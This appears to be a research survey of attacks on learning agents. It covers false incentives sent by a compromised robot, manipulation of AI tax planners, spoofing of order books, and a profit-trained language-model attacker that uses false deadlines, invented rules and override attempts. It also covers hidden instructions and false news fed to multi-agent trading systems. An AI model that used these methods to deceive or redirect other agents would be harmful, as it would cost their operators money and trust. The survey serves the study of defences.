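An idle robot harms the team without changing any robot's payoff rule. It reduced success to zero in the two-robot task and in the four-robot task that needed three on the lever, because both tasks need every robot. When the four-robot task needed only two on the lever, the other three robots still escaped. An attacker that tried to minimise its own reward produced the same pattern. A spare robot protects the team from both attacks, but it wouldn't protect against false incentives, which can reach all the other robots at once.

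Li and colleagues also built a controller that combines incentives and actions. It has two objectives: to widen the gap between the attacker's payoff and the others' average, and to raise or lower the team's total payoff. It adjusts the weight on each during training. Against LIO robots, the controller raised the attacker's reward above its teammates' in Escape Room but made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma. It had much larger effects against Reciprocators, a newer type of agent.

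| Task with Reciprocators | Success without the attacker | Success with the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Escape Room, four robots, three on the lever | over 80% | near zero |
| Escape Room, four robots, two on the lever | over 80% | below 30% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, two to four players | nearly 90% | below 10% |
| Stag hunt, two to four robots | up to 80–90% | near zero |

These figures are weak evidence about false incentives, because in the original design a Reciprocator doesn't receive incentives from other agents. According to *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024), the Reciprocator calculates its own extra reward. It keeps a balance of how much another agent has helped or harmed it, and multiplies this by how much its own current action helps or harms that agent. It therefore gets a bonus for returning a favour or retaliating. An attacker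 can influence this bonus through its actions, but it has no channel for sending a false value of 50.

The stag hunt has a similar problem. A robot gets 5 if the whole team hunts the stag together, or 1 for hunting a hare whatever the others do. The attacker learned to hunt hares, so the others could never catch a stag. A robot programmed to hunt hares from the start would have been just as effective without a controller or false payoffs.

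Li and colleagues also ran the software on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, while the simulated environment ran elsewhere. They measured processor load and temperature and found the attack added a modest load. A small robot could probably run the attack, but these measurements don't show whether it would make physical robots fail at a task. All these tests used small teams and simple tasks, and none involved a system in actual use.

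### Why the channel is easy to abuse

*MEDIATE* (2024), which covers a related token-exchange scheme, notes that agents process rewards from their peers like rewards from the environment. The learning algorithm adjusts to the total of the two. Liu and Lai's attacker had to get between the agents and their environment, and Yao and colleagues' attacker had to break into a firm. A LIO agent can already alter its teammates' payoffs, so one compromised robot in a team of four can manipulate the other three.

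LIO also requires each agent giving incentives to see what the others do and to know or estimate their policies and rewards, so a compromised robot already has much of the knowledge that attackers in other settings must gather. PIMbot's constant incentive does not use this knowledge, and an attacker that rewarded only certain actions could be harder to notice.

An attacker can also give false incentives without spending money. An outsider who promises payments must pay real money when they fall due, but LIO's incentives are only numbers. LIO penalizes a giver for them inside the calculation that sets its incentives, so an attacker that replaces this calculation with a constant avoids the penalty.

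### What limits and checks could do

Yang and colleagues' agents could send incentives of at most 2 per step in Escape Room, but this limit was part of the giver's software, so an attacker could remove it. Nikkhoo and colleagues point out that the recipients don't check what they receive. Moving the limit to the recipient would stop an incentive of 50, but a limit per step may not be enough.

Suppose the attacker sends 2 at every step in the four-robot task with two robots needed on the lever. A robot that pulls the lever at once gets 2 from the attacker and up to 2 from the robot at the door, and loses 1, for a total of at most 3. A robot that waits for all five steps gets 10. If recipients accept only 2 from each sender per episode, the attacker's constant incentive no longer rewards waiting, and pulling the lever earns up to 1 more. But the attacker could then send its 2 only to robots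 that stay put, so that a robot would get 2 for staying and at most 1 for pulling. The honest robots would have to offer more than the attacker, for instance by pooling their incentives. No limit helps in the two-robot task, where the attacker can withhold the incentive that its partner needs.

A fixed limit on incentives must also suit the task. If pulling the lever reduced a robot's reward by 3, a limit of 2 would prevent the robot at the door from offering enough to make up for it. A fall in cooperation also doesn't necessarily mean there has been an attack. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found that LIO agents in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated less after only the scale of the payoffs changed.

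Li and colleagues present PIMbot as a stress test and propose safeguards, including limits per step and per episode, authenticated messages, audits, and exploration that doesn't depend on incentives. They tested none of these safeguards. Authentication would stop outsiders from forging messages, but PIMbot's attacker is a legitimate member of the team. Extra exploration would help if the victims had really stopped exploring, but if they had learned that waiting is rewarded, it would only confirm what they had learned.

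Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, has no fixed incentives to tune. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported reward, and the agent adds the lowest reply to its payoff. The neighbour makes the opposite adjustment to its own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that keeps defecting against a cooperator reports 0, receives −3 in reply and ends up with −3, while the cooperator's −3 becomes 0. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

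This works only if the replies are true. If two neighbours truthfully reply 0 and a third falsely replies −50, the agent loses 50, because only the lowest reply counts. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave more robust ways of combining replies to future work. They chose the lowest reply to protect a single robot that the others are exploiting. Using the median would prevent a single false reply from causing this loss, but it would also ignore the exploited robot's reply.

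## Tax policies learned in simulated economies

In a simulated economy with taxes, one agent, the planner, can change everyone's payoffs, whereas LIO lets every robot change its teammates' payoffs. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) built such an economy, in which simulated workers learn how to earn money while the planner learns which tax rates serve the group best.

The planner is authorised to change the workers' payoffs, and its taxes can do good only because the workers respond to them. An outsider who gained control of the planner, or of the information it learns from, could exploit the same response.

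### Two levels of learning

Four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade with one another, and build houses, using one unit of each material per house. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the workers share the revenue equally. The planner sees incomes, possessions and market prices, but not the workers' skills.

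A worker's utility is

$$u=\frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}-L$$

where *C* is the number of coins it holds, *L* is the labour it has done, and η is its risk aversion, which determines how quickly extra coins lose their value. With η = 0.23, a worker who has 100 coins will do up to 0.35 units of labour for one more. With η = 0.11, it will do up to 0.60. A tax reduces the number of coins that a unit of labour brings in, so it changes how much each worker wants to work.

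The planner tries to maximise either the workers' average utility, with more weight on low incomes, or the product of equality and total production. The planner and the workers disrupt each other's learning, because a new tax changes which actions are best for the workers, and a good tax may score badly while the workers are still unskilled.

Zheng and colleagues staggered the training, first phasing in a penalty for labour and then taxes. They kept the taxes largely random so that the workers learned to cope with many rates. The planner began to optimise taxes only after about 30 million steps. When it began too early, it failed to improve, partly because the workers' mistakes distorted its reward.

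### What the planner learned

Zheng and colleagues first tested the method in a one-step economy, where a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the best tax rates. The planner learned nearly the same rates.

The planner did better than the Saez formula in the building economy. With four workers, it raised income-weighted utility by more than 8% and the product of equality and production by more than 12%. With ten workers, the gains were about 2% and 8.6%. The formula assumes that one worker's response to a tax doesn't affect the others, but in this economy it did. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, and the two least skilled workers earned less, although neither came near that bracket.

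The learned tax rate was highest on income between 39 and 160 coins and lowest on either side of that range. High earners learned to reduce their tax by bunching their income into some years and earning less in others, which Zheng and colleagues call tax gaming. For example, if the rate is 50% between 39 and 160 coins and 10% elsewhere, a worker who earns 150 coins in each of two years owes 118.8 in total, while one who earns 300 in the first year and nothing in the second owes 78.4. Tax gaming didn't appear under a version of the US federal tax, whose rates rise with income. Despite this gaming, the learned tax raised the most revenue overall.

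### Where an outsider could enter

There are four obvious entry points. Researchers have tested some of them, but only with honest variations or self-interested workers.

| Entry point | What researchers tested | What remains only conceivable |
|---|---|---|
| The utility assumed for workers | Taxes trained for one kind of worker and applied to another | A false utility chosen to produce a particular tax |
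| The data used to fit the simulation | Nothing directly | Altered income or census records |
| The planner's objective | Two openly stated objectives | A secret change to the definition of welfare |
| The workers' behaviour | Tax gaming and random behaviour | Workers who act so as to change the rates |

Changing the planner's objective would probably be the simplest attack, since the planner would then find the harmful taxes itself. With ten workers, the planner learned different tax schedules for its two objectives. The federal tax always scored below the Saez tax on income-weighted utility, but often scored above it on equality times production. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that the ranking of the learned taxes depends on the chosen measure of welfare. Zheng and colleagues warn that somebody could manipulate a future, larger version to increase inequality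 and hide the decision behind the AI's results.

The original work offered little opportunity for manipulation through data. In their 2021 preprint, Zheng and colleagues reported using no outside datasets and only roughly matching the simulated incomes to those of the United States. They cautioned, however, that bad training data, whether from ignorance or malice, could bias the recommendations of a tool that users train on their own records.

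The Saez formula shows how much a single estimate can matter. In the form given by Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, the marginal rate at a given income is

$$\frac{1-G}{1-G+a\,e}$$

where *G* is a social-welfare weight, *a* describes how incomes thin out towards the top, and *e* is the elasticity, or how strongly income responds to taxation. In the building economy, an ordinary regression put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the Saez tax worked best with a value of about 3. With *G* = 0.4 and *a* = 2 (illustrative values), the first estimate gives a tax rate of 26% and the second gives 9%. That error was honest. Somebody who falsified the income records behind the regression could cause one of the same size without touching the formula.

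Workers could also try to change the tax rates by influencing what the planner learns. This differs from tax gaming, which lowers a worker's bill under the rates it faces. In the four-worker economy, only the most skilled builder earns enough to fall in the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. If that worker cut its output sharply whenever the rate rose, even somewhat to its own detriment, the planner might learn to avoid high rates. This resembles an advertiser lying to their own bidding agent. Influencing the planner would be much harder in an economy with millions of workers, unless many acted together.

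### Planning for workers with different incentives

The first route, a wrong assumption about utility, has the most evidence. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2023) studies how to train a planner for agents whose incentives or rationality differ from what it expects. A small game in the paper's appendix shows the danger. In this game, the planner picks the row, and its payoff is listed first.

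| | Worker goes left | Worker goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner picks top** | 100, 100 | 50, 99 |
| **Planner picks bottom** | 99, 100 | 99, 99 |

The worker prefers left by 1, so a planner that trusts these payoffs picks top and expects 100. But if somebody lowers the worker's payoffs for left by 0.51 and raises those for right by 0.51, the worker chooses right and the planner gets 50. Picking bottom removes this risk but gives the planner 1 less than it expected from top.

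The robust planner solves

$$\max_{x_0}\;\min_{x\in X(x_0)}\;u_0(x_0,x)$$

where $x_0$ is the planner's policy, *x* is the workers' joint behaviour, $u_0$ is the planner's payoff and $X(x_0)$ is a set of plausible responses. A Stackelberg leader usually counts on one best reply, whereas this planner prepares for the worst response in the set.

The set contains approximate coarse correlated equilibria, in which no worker could gain more than ε by committing to one fixed action. It therefore also covers workers whose payoffs differ slightly from the assumed ones. If every payoff is off by at most γ, a tolerance of ε = 2γ is enough, because the worker's current payoff and the alternative may each be off by γ. The paper's formula uses γ here, but its proof supports 2γ. In the small game, where γ = 0.51, a tolerance of 1.02 would include the worker who goes right.

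Finding the worst equilibrium is NP-hard in general, but Zhao and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can approximate it in "smooth" games, where selfish play can't fall too far short of the best result for the group. In a road network where delays rise in proportion to traffic, for example, the algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium at least 40% as harmful as the worst one.

The economic simulation is too complex for that algorithm, so they used a practical substitute without the same guarantee. During training, each simulated worker learns from an altered reward:

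$$\tilde r_i=\frac{\lambda_i r_i-r_0}{1+\lambda_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the worker's real reward, $r_0$ is the planner's, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight the worker gives to its own reward. In the tax experiments $\lambda_i$ started at 20, so a worker would give up one unit of its own reward only if doing so reduced the planner's reward by more than 20 units. The algorithm then adjusts $\lambda_i$ to control how much the workers sacrifice. In effect, the designers manipulate payoffs inside the simulation so that the planner faces hostile workers before it is used.

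### What robustness gained and lost

The test closest to an attack used random games with a planner and three other players. Some opponents had the planner's reward subtracted from their own, so they gained from hurting it. Against them, an ordinary planner scored −232 on average, a robust one −53, and one trained against exactly these opponents −47. With the expected opponents, the robust planner scored 221 and the ordinary one 104, though both results varied widely.

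The tax experiments used the four-worker building economy. The planners in the table trained with a risk aversion of 0.23 and then faced other kinds of workers. Higher scores are better, but only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Tax | η = 0.23 (as in training) | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.27 | Very random workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 112 |
| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 127 |
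| Ordinary planner | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 129 |
| Robust planner | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 131 |

Robust training lowered welfare by about 3% when the workers were as expected and raised it by 33% when their risk aversion was 0.27. In the other columns it made little difference. Zhao and colleagues report that the robust planner came within the margin of error of the best tax for every type of worker, but at 0.27 the much simpler Saez formula beat it by 15%. In their abstract, they claim a 15% improvement in welfare without giving a baseline, though the figure matches the gain over no tax in the first column.

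The gain at a risk aversion of 0.27 may also be overstated, because Zhao and colleagues used validation runs at that same value to choose their robust planners and set the tolerance. They also dropped the worst six of nine evaluation runs for every method because some runs failed to stabilise. They chose a tolerance of −30, which in theory is stricter than an exact equilibrium and leaves no room for altered payoffs, so it is better treated as a tuning setting than as a guarantee against manipulation of a certain size.

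In the same experiments, a single false assumption about the workers was enough to make the learned tax worse than no tax. A planner trained for workers with a risk aversion of 0.11 scored only 253 when the true value was 0.23, compared with 326 with no tax. However, training was unreliable, so not every bad result came from a wrong assumption. A planner trained for a risk aversion of 0.27 scored 137 when that was the true value, which is also worse than no tax.

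### Workers and planners made from language models

Newer simulations replace the workers' learned programs with language models. Karten and colleagues built an economy of 100 workers in which a model receives a description of each worker, including an occupation and political views, and chooses how many hours that worker works. The model also acts as the planner, using a separate prompt, and adjusts the tax rates. The model's weights stay fixed, so the workers and the planner learn only from the record of past results in their prompts.

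The payoffs and the record of past tax rates are easy to edit. The planner's prompt lists the best tax rates so far and the welfare they produced, so one false entry would be a form of reward poisoning. A worker's description can also determine its payoff. In one example, an entrepreneur wants to keep at least 65% of each extra dollar, keeps 68%, and is satisfied. If somebody changed the 65% to 70%, the same tax would leave the entrepreneur dissatisfied. Karten and colleagues set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that a mismatch of one tax bracket halves a worker's utility.

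They didn't test such edits, but they measured the effect of removing honest instructions. The planner reached 84.9% of the best possible welfare when its prompts told it to try varied rates and later settle on the best. It reached 77.9% without the sentence about trying varied rates, and 63.0% without the one about settling. The result also depended on how long the workers had to adapt before the tax changed again. The planner reached 62.3% of the optimum with 8 steps per tax year and 90% with 128.

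*TaxAgent* (2025) also uses a language model as a tax planner and reports more equality without a large loss of productivity. None of these studies, with or without language models, includes an attacker who alters payoffs in the simulated economy. They show that the learned taxes are sensitive to assumptions and wording, but it is still unknown whether an attacker could reliably steer the planner to a chosen tax.

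### From a false simulation to a real tax

A corrupted simulation can change what people earn or pay only if a government acts on its results. Zheng and colleagues state that theirs are not ready for real policy. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up that uses real data, also describes its work as a proof of concept and doesn't endorse its policies for actual use.

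If officials did rely on such a tool, an attacker could use false numbers to make a tax that favours one group look best for everyone. This would mislead the people who read the tool's recommendation and harm taxpayers. The manipulation would be hard to spot, because Zheng and colleagues couldn't intuitively explain even the schedules learned without tampering.

They recommend that anyone who bases policy on a simulation open the code to inspection. In their experiments, repeated runs in the same setting produced similar taxes, with a median distance of 0.15 between schedules, compared with 0.57 between schedules from different settings. An independent team that reran a clean copy could therefore notice if the published schedule was far from its own. This check would fail if the team used the same falsified data or accepted the same altered definition of welfare.

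A government could also compare the predicted revenue with what it collected after the tax took effect. A large gap would justify an investigation, but it wouldn't prove tampering, because a simulation nobody tampered with could be just as wrong. The workers in Zheng and colleagues' simulation can't hide income, for example, as real taxpayers can.

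## False signals to trading systems and language-model agents

Few outsiders can set payoffs in an open market the way a planner can by setting taxes, because prices come from trades among many parties and an exchange or bank keeps the records. But an outsider can still change the payoffs that other agents expect from an action by placing orders, sending messages or publishing news.

An agent with poisoned payoffs judges its actions by results that never happened, but an agent that acts on a false signal still receives its true payoff. If the second agent learns from its payoffs, it can discover from its losses that the signal misleads. Many trading programs and language-model agents don't learn this way.

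### Spoofing an order book

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell that haven't yet found a match. Traders read it to judge demand. Spoofing means placing large orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone accepts them. For example, a trader who wants to sell at a high price can first display a large buy order. Others take this as a sign of strong demand and raise their bids, and the trader sells to them and cancels the false order. The United States outlawed the practice in 2010.

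Wang and Wellman (2017) simulated spoofing in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, and Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) extended the model in a longer paper with the same main title. In their market, 28 or 65 traders buy and sell one security, and each has only a noisy estimate of its value. Some traders ignore the order book and add a random profit margin to their own estimate. Others learn from the book how likely an order is to succeed. For a buy order at price *P*, a learning trader estimates this probability as

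$$f(P)=\frac{S(P)}{S(P)+R(P)}$$

where *S*(*P*) counts recent sell orders and successful buy orders at *P* or less, and *R*(*P*) counts buy orders at *P* or more that failed. A trader who values the security at *v* then chooses the price that maximises (*v* − *P*) *f*(*P*).

Suppose a trader values the security at 110 and is choosing between bids of 100 and 104 (illustrative numbers). The trader has counted 6 successes and 2 failures for a bid of 100, so the expected gain is 10 × 0.75 = 7.5. For 104, it has counted 9 successes and 1 failure, so the expected gain is 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, and it bids 100. A spoofer then displays a buy order for 200 units at 102 and cancels it after 10 time steps. In the model, an order counts as a full failure only after about 200 steps, so each unit of this order counts as a twentieth of a failure. If the trader counts every unit separately, the order adds 10 failures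 at 102, which count against a bid of 100. The expected gain from bidding 100 falls to 10 × 6/18 = 3.3, and the trader bids 104.

The spoofer has changed only the trader's estimate of whether a bid will succeed, not what the trader earns from a purchase at either price. Wang, Hoang and colleagues therefore compare spoofing to attacks that alter a machine-learning model's inputs as it makes a decision. The traders remember only the last two to eight trades, so the spoofer has to keep replacing its false orders.

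### What traders gain and lose by learning from the book

The researchers gave the traders eleven strategies, four of which learn from the order book, and looked for approximate equilibria under nine market conditions. Without a spoofer, some or all of the traders chose to learn from the book in every market except two small ones where values moved sharply and traders had fairly good information of their own. Learning generally increased the traders' total gains and brought prices closer to the underlying value.

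The researchers then added a spoofer that always displayed a buy order for 200 units just below the best bid, while the other traders kept their strategies. Prices rose in every market where some traders learned from the order book.

| Average change due to spoofing | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Learning traders' total gains | −184 | −238 |
| Other traders' total gains | +19 | +40 |
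| Largest possible gains from trade, for comparison | 18,389 | 43,526 |

The net loss was therefore about 0.9% of the possible gains in the small markets and 0.5% in the large ones. The traders who ignored the book did slightly better than before, because the learners had begun to offer prices that were worse for themselves.

The spoofer gained little in these simulations. In a separate test, it bought one unit, spoofed for 1,000 steps and then sold. In the small markets it earned an average of 206.1, compared with 201.8 when it waited without spoofing. In the large markets it earned 50.5, compared with 46.3. A spoofer with more units to sell could presumably earn more. The spoofer has an advantage in the model because it reacts instantly and so never has to honour a false order. Gu and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning and parameter tuning to find spoofing strategies that harmed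 the market more than Wang and Wellman's.

When the traders could change strategy in response to the spoofer, fewer of them learned from the order book, but in most markets some still did. Total gains stayed higher than in markets where nobody learned from it. The traders who still used the book gained more from its honest orders than they lost to the false ones, so the market remained vulnerable to spoofing.

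*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) used a different simulation, in which 10 fast traders read the order book and 1,000 other traders didn't. Spoofing harmed the fast traders, and larger false orders did more harm, up to a limit.

Exchanges can't treat cancelled orders alone as evidence of spoofing. Wang, Hoang and colleagues cite a finding that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on NASDAQ, half of them in less than a second. A cancellation fee might deter spoofers but would also burden honest traders who update their prices often. The researchers instead propose hiding the best few price levels on each side of the order book. This makes it harder for spoofers to place orders just behind the best bid, but it also deprives honest learners of information. Spoofers in the simulation could discover the hidden prices by sending small orders, but this cost them more than they gained. Traders can also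 protect themselves by ignoring the price levels where spoofers usually place their orders.

### The Timber Hill case

Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, worked out how an automated trading system run by the US firm Timber Hill reacted to certain patterns of trades. Between November 2007 and March 2008, they used this knowledge to move the prices of thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange. According to Information Age, they acted independently, and Larsen said that the system's behaviour was "fairly obvious" after a few trades against it.

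His account suggests that the system followed a fixed rule and reacted the same way each time. Unlike the two men, the algorithm did not learn from its results. A program that adjusted to its own profits could have learned from its true losses, because nobody had falsified its payoffs.

The exchange's monitoring software raised several automatic alarms about the trades, according to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment on Domstol.no. A court convicted both day traders in 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences. It also fined them roughly what they had earned, according to Finextra's *Norwegian day traders convicted of breaking algo and manipulating prices*. They argued that predicting an algorithm's reaction isn't market manipulation. They won on appeal, and when prosecutors took the case to the Supreme Court, it cleared them too, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day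 traders in algo cracking case*. Two expert witnesses had testified that such trading was common practice, according to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*.

### An opponent trained only on profit

Language-model agents read free text, so an opponent can mislead them with arguments and invented rules as well as orders. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, tested how much money an opponent could extract in this way. They ran four two-player games in which the players exchange messages and take up to ten turns in all:

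- **Bargaining:** the players divide 100, and each has a private cost of 30.
- **Auction:** each player makes one sealed bid for an item worth 30 to both, and the winner pays its own bid.
- **Sale:** a buyer who values a service at 80 negotiates with a seller whose cost is 40.
- **Shared project:** the project costs 100 and is worth 70 to each player. If the contributions fall short, both players get their money back.

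The attacker was always the language model GPT-5.2. An automated search wrote variations of the attacker's instructions, tested each version against the target, and kept the four that earned the most, repeating this for five rounds. The search used only the attacker's profit, with no list of known attacks and no judge of whether a message was deceptive. The researchers trained a separate attacker against each of six target models and measured each attacker's profit over 20 new games.

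| Game | Attacker's average profit before training, range over six targets | After training | Profit above which the target must lose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 20.3–22.0 | 39.1–65.0 | 40 |
| Auction | 4.5–14.5 | 16.8–29.2 | none |
| Sale | 17.9–29.1 | 36.8–60.3 | 40 |
| Shared project | 14.5–21.0 | 30.0–70.0 | 40 |

Before training, the targets looked competent. In bargaining, where a deal leaves 40 to share after costs, the attacker got only about half. After training, all six targets lost money on average in this game, although each could have ended with zero by refusing every offer. GPT-OSS-120B did worst, losing 25 on average. In the shared project, it paid the full 100 for a benefit of 70.

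GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable than the trained attacker's earnings suggest. It lost an average of 13.1 in bargaining, although the attacker's average of 39.1 was just below the 40 at which a target must lose. Since every deal gives the two players a combined 40, these averages imply that GPT-5.2 accepted 13 of the 20 offers, losing about 20 each time, and refused the other seven.

The trained attackers used false deadlines, low opening offers, invented procedures and claims to be an official. Some misrepresented the payoff rule, which never changed, for example by telling the target that the scoring was reversed so that a bad offer looked good. Wang, Politi and colleagues say that the attackers didn't mainly rely on prompt injection, which is text that poses as instructions to the model, but their catalogue of tactics includes attempts to override the target's instructions in all four games.

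### Rules learned from the losses

The researchers next gave each target the records of its worst games, asked it to summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and added these rules to its instructions without retraining the model. In bargaining, the repaired targets played the same attacker again.

| Target | Average result before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.0 | 7.0 |
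| Qwen3-32B | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.1 | 9.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.4 | 5.7 |

The rules ended the average losses, but refusing every offer would also have done so, with a score of zero. Refusal alone would have given GPT-OSS-120B 25 of the 32 points it gained. All the repaired targets still earned less than half of the 20 that an even split would have given them. Average results also became positive in the sale and the shared project. In the auction, the attacker no longer won the item for 5 or less in any game.

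These figures all come from the original attackers, which had no chance to adapt to the new rules. Wang, Politi and colleagues mention preliminary tests in which they trained new attackers against the repaired targets. Most targets continued to do well and a minority needed further rounds of repair, but they give no figures, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would last against attackers that adapt.

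### False news and compromised agents in trading systems

Some trading systems divide the work among several language-model agents. Analysts read prices, news and social media, researchers debate the evidence, a trader proposes a decision and a risk manager approves or changes it. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a false signal passes through such a system. They note that trading agents already control real money and that some have lost six-figure sums, including one that an attacker induced to transfer its funds.

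The first adversary has no access to the system and can only plant false news or hidden instructions in web pages that the analysts read. The second can tamper with one agent's instructions or input. The researchers tested both adversaries on Bitcoin and four large US technology and car companies over 61 trading days in early 2026. All the data came from after the models were trained, so the prices could not have been in their training data.

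Each attack tries to make the system choose either "buy" or "sell". It succeeds on a given day if the system makes that choice when it would otherwise have made a different one. The researchers also changed one decision at a time and calculated the effect on a simulated portfolio that started with $100,000.

| Attack | Decisions changed | Average effect per attempt | Median effect per success |
|---|---|---|---|
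| Compromised risk manager | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
| Compromised researcher | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| Hidden instructions in social-media posts | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| False news | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| Compromised trader | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

The attack on the risk manager succeeded almost every time because no later agent could correct its decision. But it cost the portfolio less per attempt than the attack on a researcher, which changed half as many decisions. The portfolio is always either fully invested or all in cash, so an order to buy has no effect if it already holds the asset. An attack can even help the victim by making it sell before the price falls.

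The dollar amounts are weak evidence of how much an attacker could earn, because the simulation assumes that the system's trades don't move prices and leaves out any position the attacker holds.

### Four ways to combine the analysts

Na and colleagues also compared four structures, each with three analysts. In a linear system, the reports pass from one agent to the next before the final decision. In a centralised system, one agent reads all the reports and decides. A hybrid system lets the analysts revise their reports after reading each other's, and a decentralised system takes a majority vote. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, already an old model when the study appeared in August 2026, under attacks meant to produce a "buy" decision. Losses are in percentage points of return over the whole period, with the attack running every day.

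| Structure | Decisions changed by false news | Return lost | Decisions changed by hidden instructions | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 14.2% | 3.2 | 28.1% | 6.5 |
| Centralised | 23.6% | 4.0 | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| Linear | 41.6% | 5.0 | 44.8% | 4.3 |
| Decentralised | 44.2% | 12.0 | 51.2% | 12.4 |

Na and colleagues conclude that the number of decisions changed doesn't predict how much money is lost. The results for single decisions support this, but the evidence from sustained attacks is mixed. For false news, the structures that changed more decisions also lost more money. For hidden instructions, the hybrid system changed the fewest decisions but had the second-largest loss. With only four structures and one quarter of market data, either pattern could be a coincidence.

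Majority voting did worst here against one corrupted analyst. On 44.6% of the days when an attack was possible, at least one honest analyst had already voted to buy, so one false vote was enough for a majority. When the attacker aimed at "sell", false news changed only 0.7% of decisions made by vote, compared with 5.6% in the centralised system. Corrupting two analysts instead of one raised the success rate of "buy" attacks through news and social media to 68.7%.

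The ranking of the structures also depends on the model. When Qwen3 replaced GPT-4.1, the hybrid system became the most vulnerable to false news meant to push it towards "sell", with 29% of decisions changed. All four structures resisted "buy" attacks better than a single agent did, though with Qwen3 the centralised system was only slightly better. The researchers repeated part of the GPT-4.1 experiment three times and found an average difference of 4.2 percentage points between runs, so the small gaps in these results may be noise.

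### Agents that don't learn from their losses

The learners in the formal results adjust their behaviour to the payoffs they receive, but in these two studies only the attacker learns. The language models have fixed weights and don't update on their profits while in use. Each bargaining game also starts afresh, so a target that has just lost 25 is as likely as before to accept the next bad offer.

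Guarantees for no-regret learners therefore don't apply to these agents. A no-regret learner that could always refuse a deal would average about zero or better in the long run, whatever its opponent did. The same limit stopped the seller from taking more than the full value from learning bidders. GPT-OSS-120B had no such guarantee and could have kept losing 25 per game indefinitely.

The theorems' finding that an attack can succeed with little interference doesn't carry over either. An attacker can often stop changing payoffs once a learner has settled on the target action, but must send a false signal for every decision made by an agent with fixed behaviour. One false article may still influence many decisions while it stays online, and the attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to learn anything. An agent that consults a written record it keeps of past results, as the language-model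 tax planner did, falls somewhere in between, because someone could falsify that record.

Other conclusions do apply here. The attacker in Yao and colleagues' study moved a whole market by corrupting one firm's payoffs, and in this system one compromised risk manager could decide for all the agents. In both settings, honest agents can spread the damage by reacting sensibly to what they see, as the learning traders did when they confirmed one another's inflated prices.

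Comparing a signal with an independent record also helps in both settings. A bargaining agent knows its own cost, so a few lines of ordinary code could reject any deal below it, whatever the other side claims about the rules. This check would prevent losses but wouldn't secure a fair share. Wang, Politi and colleagues put their rules in the model's instructions and didn't test such a check. A trading system can't protect itself so easily, because a share's payoff depends on its future price, which is unknown when the system has to decide.

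## Whether studying attacks makes systems more robust

Researchers who publish attacks on learning agents usually say that the work will help defenders. Tulane University's *CAREER* project, which the US National Science Foundation funds, puts this into practice. Its researchers build software that finds attacks automatically, then use the software as a simulated opponent when they train defences. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

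1. Systems in use, or soon to be, learn from payoffs that outsiders can reach.
2. The attacks that researchers study resemble those that people would try.
3. Knowing an attack leads to defences that nobody would have found otherwise.
4. The gain to defenders exceeds the help to attackers.
5. Agents can become robust and still respond to lawful taxes, prices and incentives.

The argument depends most on the third premise, because without better defences there is nothing to set against the help to attackers.

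### Which systems learn from payoffs within reach

Online advertising fits the first premise best. Advertisers' bids in Microsoft's search auctions were consistent with learning, and whoever runs an auction sets prices that affect every bidder's payoff.

Security patrols are a less certain case. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, report that Los Angeles Airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service schedule their patrols with software based on game theory. Researchers have also designed algorithms that learn what an attacker wants from how it responds to different patrols. The attacker can fake those responses to mislead the algorithm. But Gan and colleagues don't say that any of these agencies uses such an algorithm.

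For robots, traffic lights and power grids, much of the evidence comes from simulation. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) used four environments they call real-world. Two are simulators whose policies can run on physical robots, and the other two use records from real roads and a real power grid. In all four, the agents finish learning before the tests begin. If engineers deployed such agents without further training, an outsider could poison their payoffs only by gaining access to the developer's simulator or data before deployment.

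The first premise therefore holds for some markets and is plausible elsewhere. But none of the experiments in the earlier sections corrupted the payoffs of a learning system in commercial use, and the traders in the Timber Hill case beat a program that didn't learn.

### How realistic the attackers are

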